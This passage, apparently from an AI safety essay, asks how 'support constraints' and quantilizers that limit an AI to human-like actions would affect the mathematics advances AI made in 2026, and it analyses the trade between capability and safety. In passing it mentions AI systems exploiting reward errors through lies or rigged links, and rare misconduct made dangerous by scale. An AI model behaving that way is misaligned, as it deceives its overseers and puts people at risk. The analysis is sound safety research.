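A support constraint should reduce capability most on problems that no person has solved, and AI systems solved many such problems in the autumn of 2026. None of these systems was under a support constraint, so what follows is an inference about what such a constraint would have excluded.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. These figures don't show how much of the work used methods that mathematicians already knew.

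The search for elliptic curves of high rank is the clearest case of AI using a known method. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its rank measures how rich its set of solutions in whole numbers and fractions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) traces the technique to the mathematician Noam Elkies, who pioneered it in 2006. A limit that allowed Elkies's steps would probably have allowed much of this work, because the gain came from pushing a human technique further.

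OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is well defined in four dimensions also built on people's work. The outside committee that accepted the proof wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited this earlier research. Building on earlier work looks more like recombination than invention, though such a proof can still contain a step that nobody would have tried.

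The new multiplication algorithm is harder to classify. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), it multiplies whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, which most experts had believed was impossible. People rarely look for something they think is impossible, so the overall plan was probably far outside what mathematicians would do. But each step in finding the algorithm could still have been one a human would take, and nobody has measured how probable those steps were under a model of human mathematicians.

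Limiting single steps generally works well for proofs. A computer-checked proof consists of small inferences that any mathematician would accept, and its novelty comes from their choice and order. A strict support constraint on each inference would therefore exclude almost nothing, though a probability threshold might exclude an unlikely construction that the proof depends on. A ratio cap on whole proofs would severely limit the AI. If mathematicians would write a certain proof once in a billion attempts, a tenfold cap lets the AI write it at most once in 100 million.

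The constraint also has little to protect against in computer-checked proofs. The checker accepts only valid proofs, so the reward leaves much less room for the errors that a lie or a rigged link exploits. Developers could leave the text of a proof unrestricted and limit the AI's other actions, such as the commands it runs and the messages it sends. This would not help with discoveries in medicine or engineering, which are tested by experiments in the world that may themselves be dangerous.

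### Is a constrained system safer only because it is weaker?

One objection to all these limits is that they trade capability for safety at a fixed rate. This is partly true of quantilizers, because a smaller q raises the cap on the probability of good and bad actions alike.

However, how much safety is given up for a useful action depends on how often people take that action. Suppose people take the useful action with probability u and a harmful one with probability h. For the AI to take the useful action every time, the cap must let it take actions up to 1/u times as often as people do. The probability of the harmful action can then rise to at most h/u. In the table, h is one in a million.

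| How often people take the useful action | Highest rate of the harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000, like move 37 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | Every time |

When demonstrators take the useful action more often than the harmful one, a support threshold between h and u does even better because it rules out the harm completely, as in the earlier example of corridors and rooms.

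So the objection is mostly wrong about reliability, where people already do the right thing fairly often. It is mostly right about actions as rare as the harms to prevent, and for steps that no human would take, the constraint gives up the gain entirely. (These figures assume a perfect model of the human.)

In some cases, such as Diplomacy and much of offline reinforcement learning, the constraint leaves capability unchanged or even improves it. The pessimistic imitator asks for help, which takes up people's time more than it reduces the AI's ability.

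A support-constrained AI that chose, at every step, the best action a skilled person might take, in millions of conversations at once, would outperform any single worker. But the same reliability and scale would make its rare misconduct more dangerous, so it could be much more capable than a person but less safe.
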